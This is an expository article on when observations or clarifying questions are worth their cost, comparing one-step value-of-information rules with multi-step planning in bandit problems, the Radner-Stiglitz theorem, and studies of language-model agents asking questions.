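In one test, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, for a reward of 1. If the animals are equally likely, a guess is right with probability 1/100. An accurate answer that rules something out raises this to 2/100 on average, so the first answer adds 0.01 to the expected reward. If each question deducts 0.05 from the reward, a one-step rule with exact beliefs would never ask. Yet seven questions that each split the remaining animals about evenly would identify the animal and deduct only 0.35, leaving a net reward of 0.65.

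Here too, the first answers are worth little on their own. With n animals left, the next answer is worth 1/n, so its value doubles each time the agent halves the list. At a price of 0.05, a single answer is worth buying only when fewer than 20 animals remain, and an agent that never asks doesn't narrow the list that far.

Dong and colleagues' agent did ask questions, because it greatly overestimated their value. In one published game, it valued its first question, whether the animal is a mammal, at 0.26. The exact value is 0.01, or at most 0.02 if "maybe" is a possible answer. One likely cause is that the model becomes too confident after imagining an answer.

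In the other, higher-stakes half of the test, the agent had to choose among 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis earned 10. If all 15 are equally likely, the first exact answer is worth 10/15, or about 0.67, well above the price of 0.05. The next answer is worth even more, so an agent following the one-step rule starts asking and continues.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Each total combines ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before costs.

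| Method | Total at a price of 0.01 | Total at a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always ask 10 questions | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Always ask 20 about animals, 10 about diseases | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Stop at 90% confidence | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Decision value | 14.14 | 9.07 |

At the lower price, the agent stopped slightly too soon. It asked 11.8 questions per animal game and was right 76% of the time, while asking all 20 raised its accuracy to 87%. The extra accuracy was worth 0.11 per game, and the extra questions cost 0.08.

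With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent asked too many questions at high prices. At 0.20 per question, its total score was −0.96, compared with 0 for asking nothing. A one-step rule with correct beliefs doesn't ask too many questions when all of them come before the choice, so the loss probably came from bad probability estimates. Dong and colleagues also report two sets of Gemini results that disagree (8.64 and 7.38 for the same method at a price of 0.01), so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

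In the other tasks, one or two answers were enough. When recommending flights at a cost of 0.01 per question, the decision-value agent asked 1.5 questions on average and earned 0.36 before costs, the same as an agent that always asked four. In an online shopping task at 0.05 per question, an agent that asked nothing scored 0.54 and the decision-value agent scored 0.52.

### Information that doesn't improve the decision

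Choosing questions by information gain would fix the slow start in the animal game. A question that splits 100 animals evenly gives 1 bit, while "Is it an otter?" gives about 0.08 bits. Both have a decision value of 0.01, so an agent using decision value has no reason to prefer the even split.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly asks the question with the highest expected information gain, which it calculates from the language model's predictions of the answers. The paper reports large improvements over simply prompting the model, both in Twenty Questions and in tests where the agent infers a user's preferences.

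The drawback of information gain is that an answer can be informative without being useful. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) show in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that information gain equals decision value when the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth. Any change in belief counts under that reward, but under an ordinary reward an answer has value only if it can lead to a better action. Its value can therefore be zero, as it was for the Beta(1, 2) arm.

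The comparison is between two agents that differ mainly in the score they use to decide whether to ask. Given an ambiguous question, such as who played Santa in a film that exists in several versions, the language model lists five things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then writes five clarifying questions, simulates the user's reply under each meaning, drafts an answer after each reply, and rates that answer from 0 to 1. The agent asks the best question if doing so gives a higher expected rating, after subtracting costs, than answering immediately. The other agent uses a measure of certainty instead of the rating.

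Messages incur a penalty only beyond a word limit, and the penalty rises with length. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 380 test cases with a simulated user. Another language model scored the final answers for correctness.

| Free words per message (agent / user) | Decision value: questions asked | Decision value: correctness | Information gain: questions asked | Information gain: correctness |
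|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| 250 / 125 | 4.4 | 0.551 | 6.9 | 0.523 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.6 | 0.553 | 9.1 | 0.536 |

The information-gain agent kept asking questions after the decision-value agent stopped, but it didn't benefit from doing so. This suggests that one answer usually settled what the user meant, because the extra questions should have helped if users' answers were often useful only in combination. But the differences are small, and when people preferred one of two answers, the scoring model agreed with them in only 41 of 57 cases. Ordinary prompting, with no calculation of value, scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions.

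In a second version, the user could correct a wrong answer, so the decision-value agent weighed asking a question against answering now and being corrected later. At the highest word limit, it averaged 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, down from 5.6 questions. This avoids the mistake of asking for information that would soon arrive anyway, although here the correction also takes some of the user's time. The information-gain agent's best score was slightly higher, 0.577 against 0.569, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for the decision-value agent.

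Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their decision-value agent on *ADAPT* (2025), a set of simulated cooking tasks in which users have hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of users' preferences, the agent satisfied 59% of preferences for the users in those examples and 56% for new users. A model that the benchmark's creators trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The creators acknowledge that their training didn't penalize questions. Without the examples, the decision-value agent satisfied about 50%, so the examples accounted for much of its advantage.

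The scoring in these tasks suits a one-step rule because the reward is the share of preferences that the agent satisfies. Suppose a user has ten independent preferences, each with two equally likely possibilities. Learning one raises the expected share by 0.05, whatever the agent knows about the others. If the user rewarded the agent only for satisfying all ten, the first answer would raise the chance of success from about 0.001 to 0.002. With a deduction of 0.01 per question, a one-step agent would ask all ten questions under the share-based reward. It would ask none under the all-or-nothing reward, even though asking all ten would guarantee success for a total deduction of 0.10.

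An agent that uses information gain also needs a separate rule for when to stop asking. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that asks survey questions to learn a user's values. The system stops when the best remaining question scores below a fixed fraction of the first question's score, regardless of how much the user's time is worth.

Companies that train language models face the same choice when they buy preference labels. For each label, a person marks the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict these judgements. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that a label can require expert knowledge, for example in medicine. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that pairing responses in a tournament by approximate information gain worked best when labels were scarce. A single label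 probably changes few of the reward model's decisions, so its decision value could be close to zero even if thousands of labels together are worth buying. The label budget determines when the tournament method stops.

### Planning several questions ahead

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their agents with one that plans several questions together, so their results don't show how much the one-step assumption worsens the agents' decisions. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. They trained language models to ask questions, rewarding each question either for its own expected information gain or for the gain over two or three questions.

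They first used a medical puzzle in which planning should matter. There are 32 possible diseases and three groups of eight tests, but only one group is informative for each patient. A further test shows which group that is but reveals nothing about the disease, like the indicator measurement described earlier. The model trained to look one step ahead skipped this test, while the model trained to look two steps ahead learned to take it first. The two-step model identified the disease in 3.1% of cases after one test, compared with 5.2% for the one-step model, but in 75.0% after five tests, compared with 30.2%. These figures come from one training run of each model.

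In ordinary Twenty Questions, planning ahead helped little. The model trained on one-question gains obtained about 0.48 bits per question over whole games. Over the next three questions from the same positions, the best model trained to look further ahead gained only 0.017 bits more per question. After five questions, the model trained on three-question gains correctly predicted 32.7% of facts about the hidden object, compared with 29.7% for the one-question model. By question 20, this advantage had disappeared.

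A likely reason is that the best question to ask now usually also helps later. A question that splits the candidates evenly gives the most information immediately and leaves two smaller groups that the agent can split again. The model's average of 0.48 bits is well below the maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer, so it probably loses more by failing to generate such questions than by asking them in the wrong order.

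How an agent interprets answers can also matter more than how far ahead it plans. In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier planner that looks ahead in Twenty Questions and eliminates every candidate that an answer seems to rule out. The planner found the hidden object in 60.4% of games. They then changed it to lower those candidates' probabilities instead, and to stop at 80% confidence. With the same lookahead, the changed planner succeeded in 90.1% of games, but the average game grew from 7.2 turns to 12.8.

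In *Depth or Description?*, Sengupta (2026) compared planners that look different numbers of questions ahead and subtract a penalty for each question. On nine ordinary data sets, including handwritten digits and wine samples, looking three questions ahead instead of two raised the average score by 0.010, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The uncertainty range was −0.013 to 0.032, so there may have been no gain.

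Sengupta also shows that an agent using information gain can overlook answers that matter only together, depending on what it measures information about. Suppose the right action depends on whether two yes-or-no answers match, and all four combinations are equally likely. The first answer gives one bit of information about the pair of answers, but none about whether they match, and so none about the right action. The agent therefore has a reason to ask if it measures information about the pair, but not if it measures information about the action.

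One of Sengupta's planners uses both scores. For each possible first question, it simulates continuing with whichever questions give the most information about the underlying situation, then calculates the decision value of that sequence minus its price. It can stop after any answer. In the animal game, such a planner would choose questions that split the list evenly and calculate that seven of them are worth far more than 0.35. On a noisy version of the puzzle with groups of tests, Sengupta's planner did about as well as full planning three questions ahead, with roughly a twelfth of the computation.

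This planner can fail if its description of the situation includes irrelevant details. Suppose the agent in the matching example can ask at most two questions, and a third question is available that has four possible answers but no bearing on the action. If the description includes the answer to that question, asking it gives the most information about the situation. The planner's calculation then always wastes one of the two questions on it, so asking appears worthless.

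Sengupta's own version of Twenty Questions used answers that language models had given in advance. In a test with 188 objects, looking three questions ahead instead of two raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points. Wrong predictions about the answers had a much larger effect. In a test with 111 objects, the planner that looked three questions ahead identified 48–50% of the objects when its predictions came from the same family of models as the answers, and 18–19% when they came from a different family. Planning for both families at once recovered most of the loss.

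## What the cases share, and when a one-step rule is enough

The table shows the net gain over never querying in each worked case, after subtracting payments and any reward lost by observing. Each observation costs 1, except in the test with two unknown arms, where it costs 0.5, and the animal game, where it costs 0.05.

| Case | Next-action rule | Knowledge gradient × steps left | Gain from a longer plan | Cause |
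|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) arm against a known 0.5, 100 steps | Never queries | Queries once, gains 7.25 | 7.45 | The next-action rule counts one later step out of 99 |
| Beta(1, 2) arm against a known 0.5, 1,000 steps | Never queries | Never queries | 20.7 | One success only ties the arms |
| Noisy arm, 1 unit behind, 10,000 steps | Never queries | Never queries | 386.7 | One reward is mostly noise |
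| Arm with a success rate of 1/3 or 2/3, 1,000 uses | Never queries | Queries once, gains 26.8 | 64.2 | The second result can at most restore a tie |
| Route with two unknown rewards, 101 episodes | Never queries | Never queries | 10.5 | The rewards are useful only together |
| Pilot followed by a launch, 100 steps | Waits until step 90, gains 98.9 | Queries at step 1, gains 116.7 | 116.7 | The stakes rise later |
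| Arms with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, 30 steps | Never queries | Queries once, gains 4.7 | About 7.5 | BAMCP also almost never queried, because its simulated agent didn't learn |
| Guessing one of 100 animals | Never asks | Never asks | 0.64 | The first answers leave a long list |

In the first row, full lookahead gains only 0.2 units more than the knowledge gradient. Full lookahead always makes a second query there, and makes a third only if the first two results disagree. In that row and in the pilot, the main mistake is counting too little of the time in which the agent can use what it learns, and multiplying by the number of steps left corrects it. In most of the other rows, the mistake is counting too few observations.

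### Why one observation can be worth nothing

Information has value only if it can change a choice. De Lara and Gossner (2022) make this precise in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, proving that an observation has positive value if and only if there is some chance that its result will make a currently best action no longer best.

They illustrate it with two possible states of the world and three useful actions. The first action yields 3 in state one and nothing in state two, the second yields 2 in either state, and the third yields nothing in state one and 2.5 in state two. The second action is best when p, the probability of state two, is between 1/3 and 4/5.

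Suppose p is 1/2 and an observation points to the true state 60% of the time. One observation moves p to 0.4 or 0.6. Both values are in the range where the agent takes the second action, so the observation is worth zero. Two observations that both point to state one move p to about 0.31, where the first action gives an average reward of 2.08, compared with 2 for the second. The probability that both point to state one is 0.26, so the pair is worth 0.02.

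On a graph of expected reward against p, each action is a straight line, and the agent's best expected reward is the height of the highest line at each p. This forms a curve of straight segments that bends upwards wherever the best action changes. An observation replaces the current p with several possible values that average to it. The agent gains only if at least one of these values lies beyond a bend, because otherwise the average height stays the same.

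The query's value also depends on what else the agent will learn. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) points out that a small purchase of information can become worthwhile if free information will arrive later. Suppose an agent with the Beta(1, 2) arm knows that it will receive one free result after step 500 of 1,000. A query at step 1 now provides the first of two results, which together are worth 1/60 per step, or 8.3 units over the last 500 steps. The query costs 1.2. Its knowledge gradient is still zero because the calculation leaves out the second result.

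### Radner and Stiglitz's theorem

In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing. Chade and Schlee (2001) restate and extend their theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*.

Let θ measure the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none, and let V(θ) be the agent's expected reward when it acts on that information. The original theorem assumes a finite number of possible states and results. It also requires two kinds of smoothness:

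- The probability of each result changes smoothly as θ rises from zero.
- When θ is close to zero, the agent has a best action close to the one it would take with no information, whatever the result.

Under these conditions, V has a slope of zero at θ = 0. With no information, the agent takes the same action after every result. A slight increase in θ makes some results more likely and others less so, but in each state these changes add up to zero. Since nearly the same action follows every result, shifting probability between results barely changes the expected reward.

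Information can't lower an agent's expected reward, because the agent can always ignore it. So if a larger amount of information is worth something, the curve of value against amount must start flat and become steeper, which gives increasing returns over some range. An agent that pays a fixed price per unit will buy either nothing or a substantial amount, and a small change in price can switch it between the two.

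The theorem concerns arbitrarily small amounts of information, but a query provides a fixed amount, so the theorem doesn't prove that a single query is worth nothing, even approximately. To determine that, the agent has to check whether one result can move its belief past a bend. But the theorem does show that a slow start doesn't require unusual assumptions.

### Where the theorem fails

Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and results, and give examples showing what happens when its conditions fail.

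In one case, two actions start out tied. The state is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the agent chooses a stake between 0 and 1 and earns the stake times the state. The agent first sees one of two results, one of which is slightly more likely, by θ, when the state is 1 than when it is −1. Staking 1 after that result and 0 after the other earns θ/2 on average. The first small amount of information is worth as much as the same amount added later, because any change in belief breaks the tie. The Beta(1, 1) arm and the known 0.5 are tied in the same way.

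In another example, the agent usually learns almost nothing, but with a small probability it learns the state for certain. Raising that probability slightly has a positive value from the start, because a conclusive result changes the agent's belief a lot, even if it is rare.

De Lara and Gossner use the example of a homeowner deciding whether to insure, and for how much, to show that the value of information depends on the agent's starting belief. Suppose the homeowner learns that the chance of a loss is higher or lower than expected by a small amount ε. If the expected chance is well below the level at which insurance becomes worthwhile, the information is worth nothing. At exactly that level, its value is proportional to ε. Above it, the homeowner adjusts the cover slightly, and the value is proportional to ε², which is positive but much smaller.

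As the time an agent spends watching a noisy signal shrinks to zero, the value of watching per unit of time approaches zero if the agent clearly favours one action, and grows without bound if its best actions are tied. If the agent can adjust its action smoothly, the value per unit of time approaches a positive, finite limit.

This explains the noisy arm. Chade and Schlee note that repeated normal observations break one of the theorem's smoothness conditions, because the first few spread the possible results apart too quickly. That makes the first observation valuable when the two estimates are equal, but with a gap of 1 unit the agent has a clear favourite, so the value still starts at zero.

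If the agent instead watches for sudden events, such as machine failures, a short period of watching can be valuable even when the agent has a clear favourite, provided a single event would change its choice. The value depends on how far one result can move the belief, and the average movement can be small even when a rare result moves it a lot. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) gives a test that rules out such exceptions for every possible set of rewards. If the average distance that beliefs move shrinks faster than the amount of information, the first small amount is worth nothing to any agent.

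A valuable first observation also doesn't guarantee that later ones are worth less. In another example from Chade and Schlee, the agent's possible reward has no upper limit, and the value of normally distributed observations grows exponentially with their number. The first observation is worth something, and each later one is worth more than the one before. They cite a proof by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that the added value eventually shrinks when the numbers of actions and states are finite. However, the decline may begin only after many queries.

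### Measuring information differently

Chade and Schlee prove that changing the units can't remove the slow start. If the agent's net benefit dips before it rises, relabelling the same series of purchases only stretches or squeezes the graph, and the dip remains.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gets a different answer by also changing what the agent can buy. He measures information by how far the agent's beliefs move on average, for example by the expected fall in uncertainty in bits. For each amount, the agent can pick the kind of observation that helps its decision most. The first small amount of information then always has a positive value, and the value is concave throughout, meaning each further unit adds no more than the one before.

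The proof relies on lotteries. Suppose an experiment provides 1 bit. The agent can get half a bit on average by tossing a coin and running the experiment only on heads, which is worth half as much as always running it. So a smaller amount of information never has to be worth less per bit than a larger one.

A lottery of this kind would make the Beta(1, 2) arm easy to value. Suppose a 1-unit ticket gives a one in eight chance of seeing the arm's next eight rewards. On average the ticket buys one observation, and it provides no more bits than a single ordinary observation. But eight observations together can change the agent's choice, so with 1,000 steps the ticket gains 2.6 units after costs. An agent that values only the next purchase would buy the ticket but refuse a single observation at the same price.

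Whitmeyer's result doesn't justify one-step query rules in the paid-reward problem, because the agent can buy only a single noisy reward and can't exchange it for a small chance of something decisive. Whitmeyer also examines the opposite extreme, in which an opponent picks the least useful kind of observation for each amount of information. With finitely many states and useful actions, small amounts are then worth nothing from almost every starting belief. A single reward from an arm falls between these extremes, so the agent has to calculate the value of observing it for its own problem.

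### When looking one step ahead is enough

In the simplest case, a one-step rule is safe because a single observation settles the whole choice. In the pilot project, one query revealed the unknown arm's reward exactly and there was nothing else to learn, so it was correct to assume that no later query would follow. On the route with two unknown rewards, however, one query revealed one reward exactly but left the choice between routes open.

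The next-action rule needs the stricter condition that the observation can help only one action. This holds when two steps are left. It also holds when a free report will reveal the same thing right after the next action, and in that case using the knowledge gradient leads to overpaying.

One-step rules are also sound when each further observation is worth less than the last after every possible series of results, not just on average. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) shows that this holds when the agent has to estimate a number, its loss is the square of its error, and its beliefs and the noise are normal. For the noisy arm, the agent's belief is normal with a variance of 1, and the noise is normal with a variance of 25. If the task were only to estimate the arm's average reward, the first observation would reduce the expected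 loss by 0.0385, the second by 0.0356 and the third by 0.0331, whatever the results. But when the task is to choose between this arm and one that is 1 unit better, the second observation adds over a thousand times as much as the first.

Even with squared error, a one-step rule isn't always enough, because an agent that is nearly certain needs more than one surprising result before it changes its answer by much. Bikhchandani and Mamer consider an agent that is 99% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question and can buy signals that are right 75% of the time. The first signal reduces the expected loss by 0.00013 and the second by 0.00028. With signals that are right 95% of the time, the reductions are 0.0014 and 0.0056, so the second signal is worth almost four times as much as the first.

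A third condition, from Hay and colleagues, is that an agent following the one-step rule would also decline to observe in every situation it could reach by observing more.

With several arms, diminishing returns also have to hold across arms, so that observing one never makes another more worth observing. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Wang and Powell prove that if it holds after every series of results, the knowledge gradient achieves at least a fixed share of the best possible gain from N observations:

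1 − (1 − 1/N)^N

The guarantee is 75% for two observations, 65% for ten, and never below 63%. The same guarantee holds under the weaker assumption that returns diminish on average, but only for an artificial measure of performance. That measure values each set of observations as if the agent had fixed it in advance, ignoring the results that led the agent to choose it.

For two arms with normal rewards, their formulas also show when the property starts to hold across arms. In the noisy example, if the agent is instead equally uncertain about both arms, observing either arm raises the value of observing the other until the agent has observed each 25 times. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold early on, when the agent most needs it.

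In experiments, Wang and Powell compared the knowledge gradient with several other methods, some with proven limits on their errors, and found that no method was best on every problem or by every measure. They conclude that a guarantee alone is a poor guide to which method will do best.

### Choosing what to observe and deciding whether to pay

Wang and Powell report the stronger result that the knowledge gradient is optimal for two alternatives with normal rewards, whatever the number of observations, if the agent has a fixed budget and must choose only at the end. This may seem to conflict with its failure to query the noisy arm even once.

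With two arms, the gap d between the estimates is the same whichever arm the agent observes. The two scores therefore differ only in u, the amount by which an observation is likely to move an estimate, and the knowledge gradient always picks the arm with the larger u. Observing that arm removes the most uncertainty about which arm is better. With normal rewards, the size of this reduction doesn't depend on the observed reward, and it shrinks each time the agent observes the same arm, so taking the largest reduction every time gives the largest total reduction.

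This argument uses only the order of the two scores, so it would still hold if both were a million times too small. But the size of a score matters when the agent decides whether to pay, because it has to compare the score with the price.

In the noisy example, the known arm scores exactly zero and the unknown arm scores 0.000000006. With 95 observations already paid for, the knowledge gradient correctly allocates all of them to the unknown arm, the batch that nets 386.7 units in the table. If the agent must pay 1 for each observation, an agent using the same score buys none. The optimality result is correct, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should buy the next observation.

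*Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2017) reaches a similar division for several related sources of information. Suppose an agent wants to know a quantity x. One source gives a noisy reading of x + y and another gives a noisy reading of y, which the agent doesn't care about in itself. If x and y are initially unrelated, a reading of y alone gives no information about x, but it makes the first source more useful.

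In their model, the agent makes a fixed number of observations in each period, and the one-step rule picks those that most reduce the agent's uncertainty about the quantity that matters. They prove that with normal beliefs and noise, this rule is optimal from the start if the number of observations per period is large enough. If the number is smaller, the rule still becomes optimal after some finite time for almost all sets of sources. As evidence builds up, the sources provide nearly independent information, so the agent can value each one separately.

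The large-block result supports grouping observations, as the clinic did when it sold averages of 25 rewards, but the agent must still decide separately when to stop. Liang and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't see rewards from its actions, so it never has to give up a better arm to observe a source. For an agent that pays for observations, their theorem supports using a simple rule to choose what to observe next, once a different calculation has shown that observing is worthwhile.

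### A check before refusing

A one-step rule's refusal to buy an observation is easy to check when there is one unknown arm. The agent calculates g(n)/n, the average value per observation that KG(*) uses, for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the average rises anywhere in the series, the agent should distrust the refusal.

The table shows these averages for five situations, multiplied by 1,000 later steps and before any costs:

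| Situation | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) against 0.5 | 83.3 | 41.7 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 7.4 |
| Beta(1, 2) against 0.5 | 0 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Beta(1, 3) against 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Noisy arm, 1 unit behind | 0.000006 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Rate of 1/3 or 2/3, after one success | 0 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The averages fall from the start only in the first row, where the knowledge gradient does almost as well as full lookahead. The Beta(1, 3) arm shows why the series should continue past two. The last row shows why the agent should repeat the check each time the rule's answer is not to buy. Before any observations, the rule correctly leads the agent to buy and the averages for that arm also fall from the start, so the warning appears only after the first result.

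The agent can stop doubling the batch size once a batch costs more than perfect information would be worth over the remaining steps. For the Beta(1, 2) arm with 1,000 steps and a price of 1, perfect information would be worth 41.7 units. Each observation costs 1.17 units, including the lost reward, so the largest batch the agent needs to try is 32.

A batch has to contain the observations that are useful in combination. On the route with two unknown rewards, querying only the first reward has no value, even a hundred times, so the agent should evaluate a batch with one query of each. When both arms are uncertain, it should also consider batches that split the queries between them.

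A rising average doesn't prove that the agent should query. The one-step refusal is wrong if some batch's gain over the remaining steps exceeds its full cost, including the reward lost by observing. The refusal may also be wrong when no such batch exists. With 1,000 steps and a price of 1, no fixed batch is worthwhile for the Beta(1, 3) arm, but querying until a failure or a third success gains about 1.9 units, because three times in four the agent pays for only one query.

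The agent is certainly right to refuse a query if perfect information over the remaining steps is worth less than the query costs. For the Beta(1, 3) arm, perfect information is worth 15.6 units, so this test doesn't determine whether to query either. In such cases the agent needs full lookahead, which is a small calculation when only one arm is unknown.
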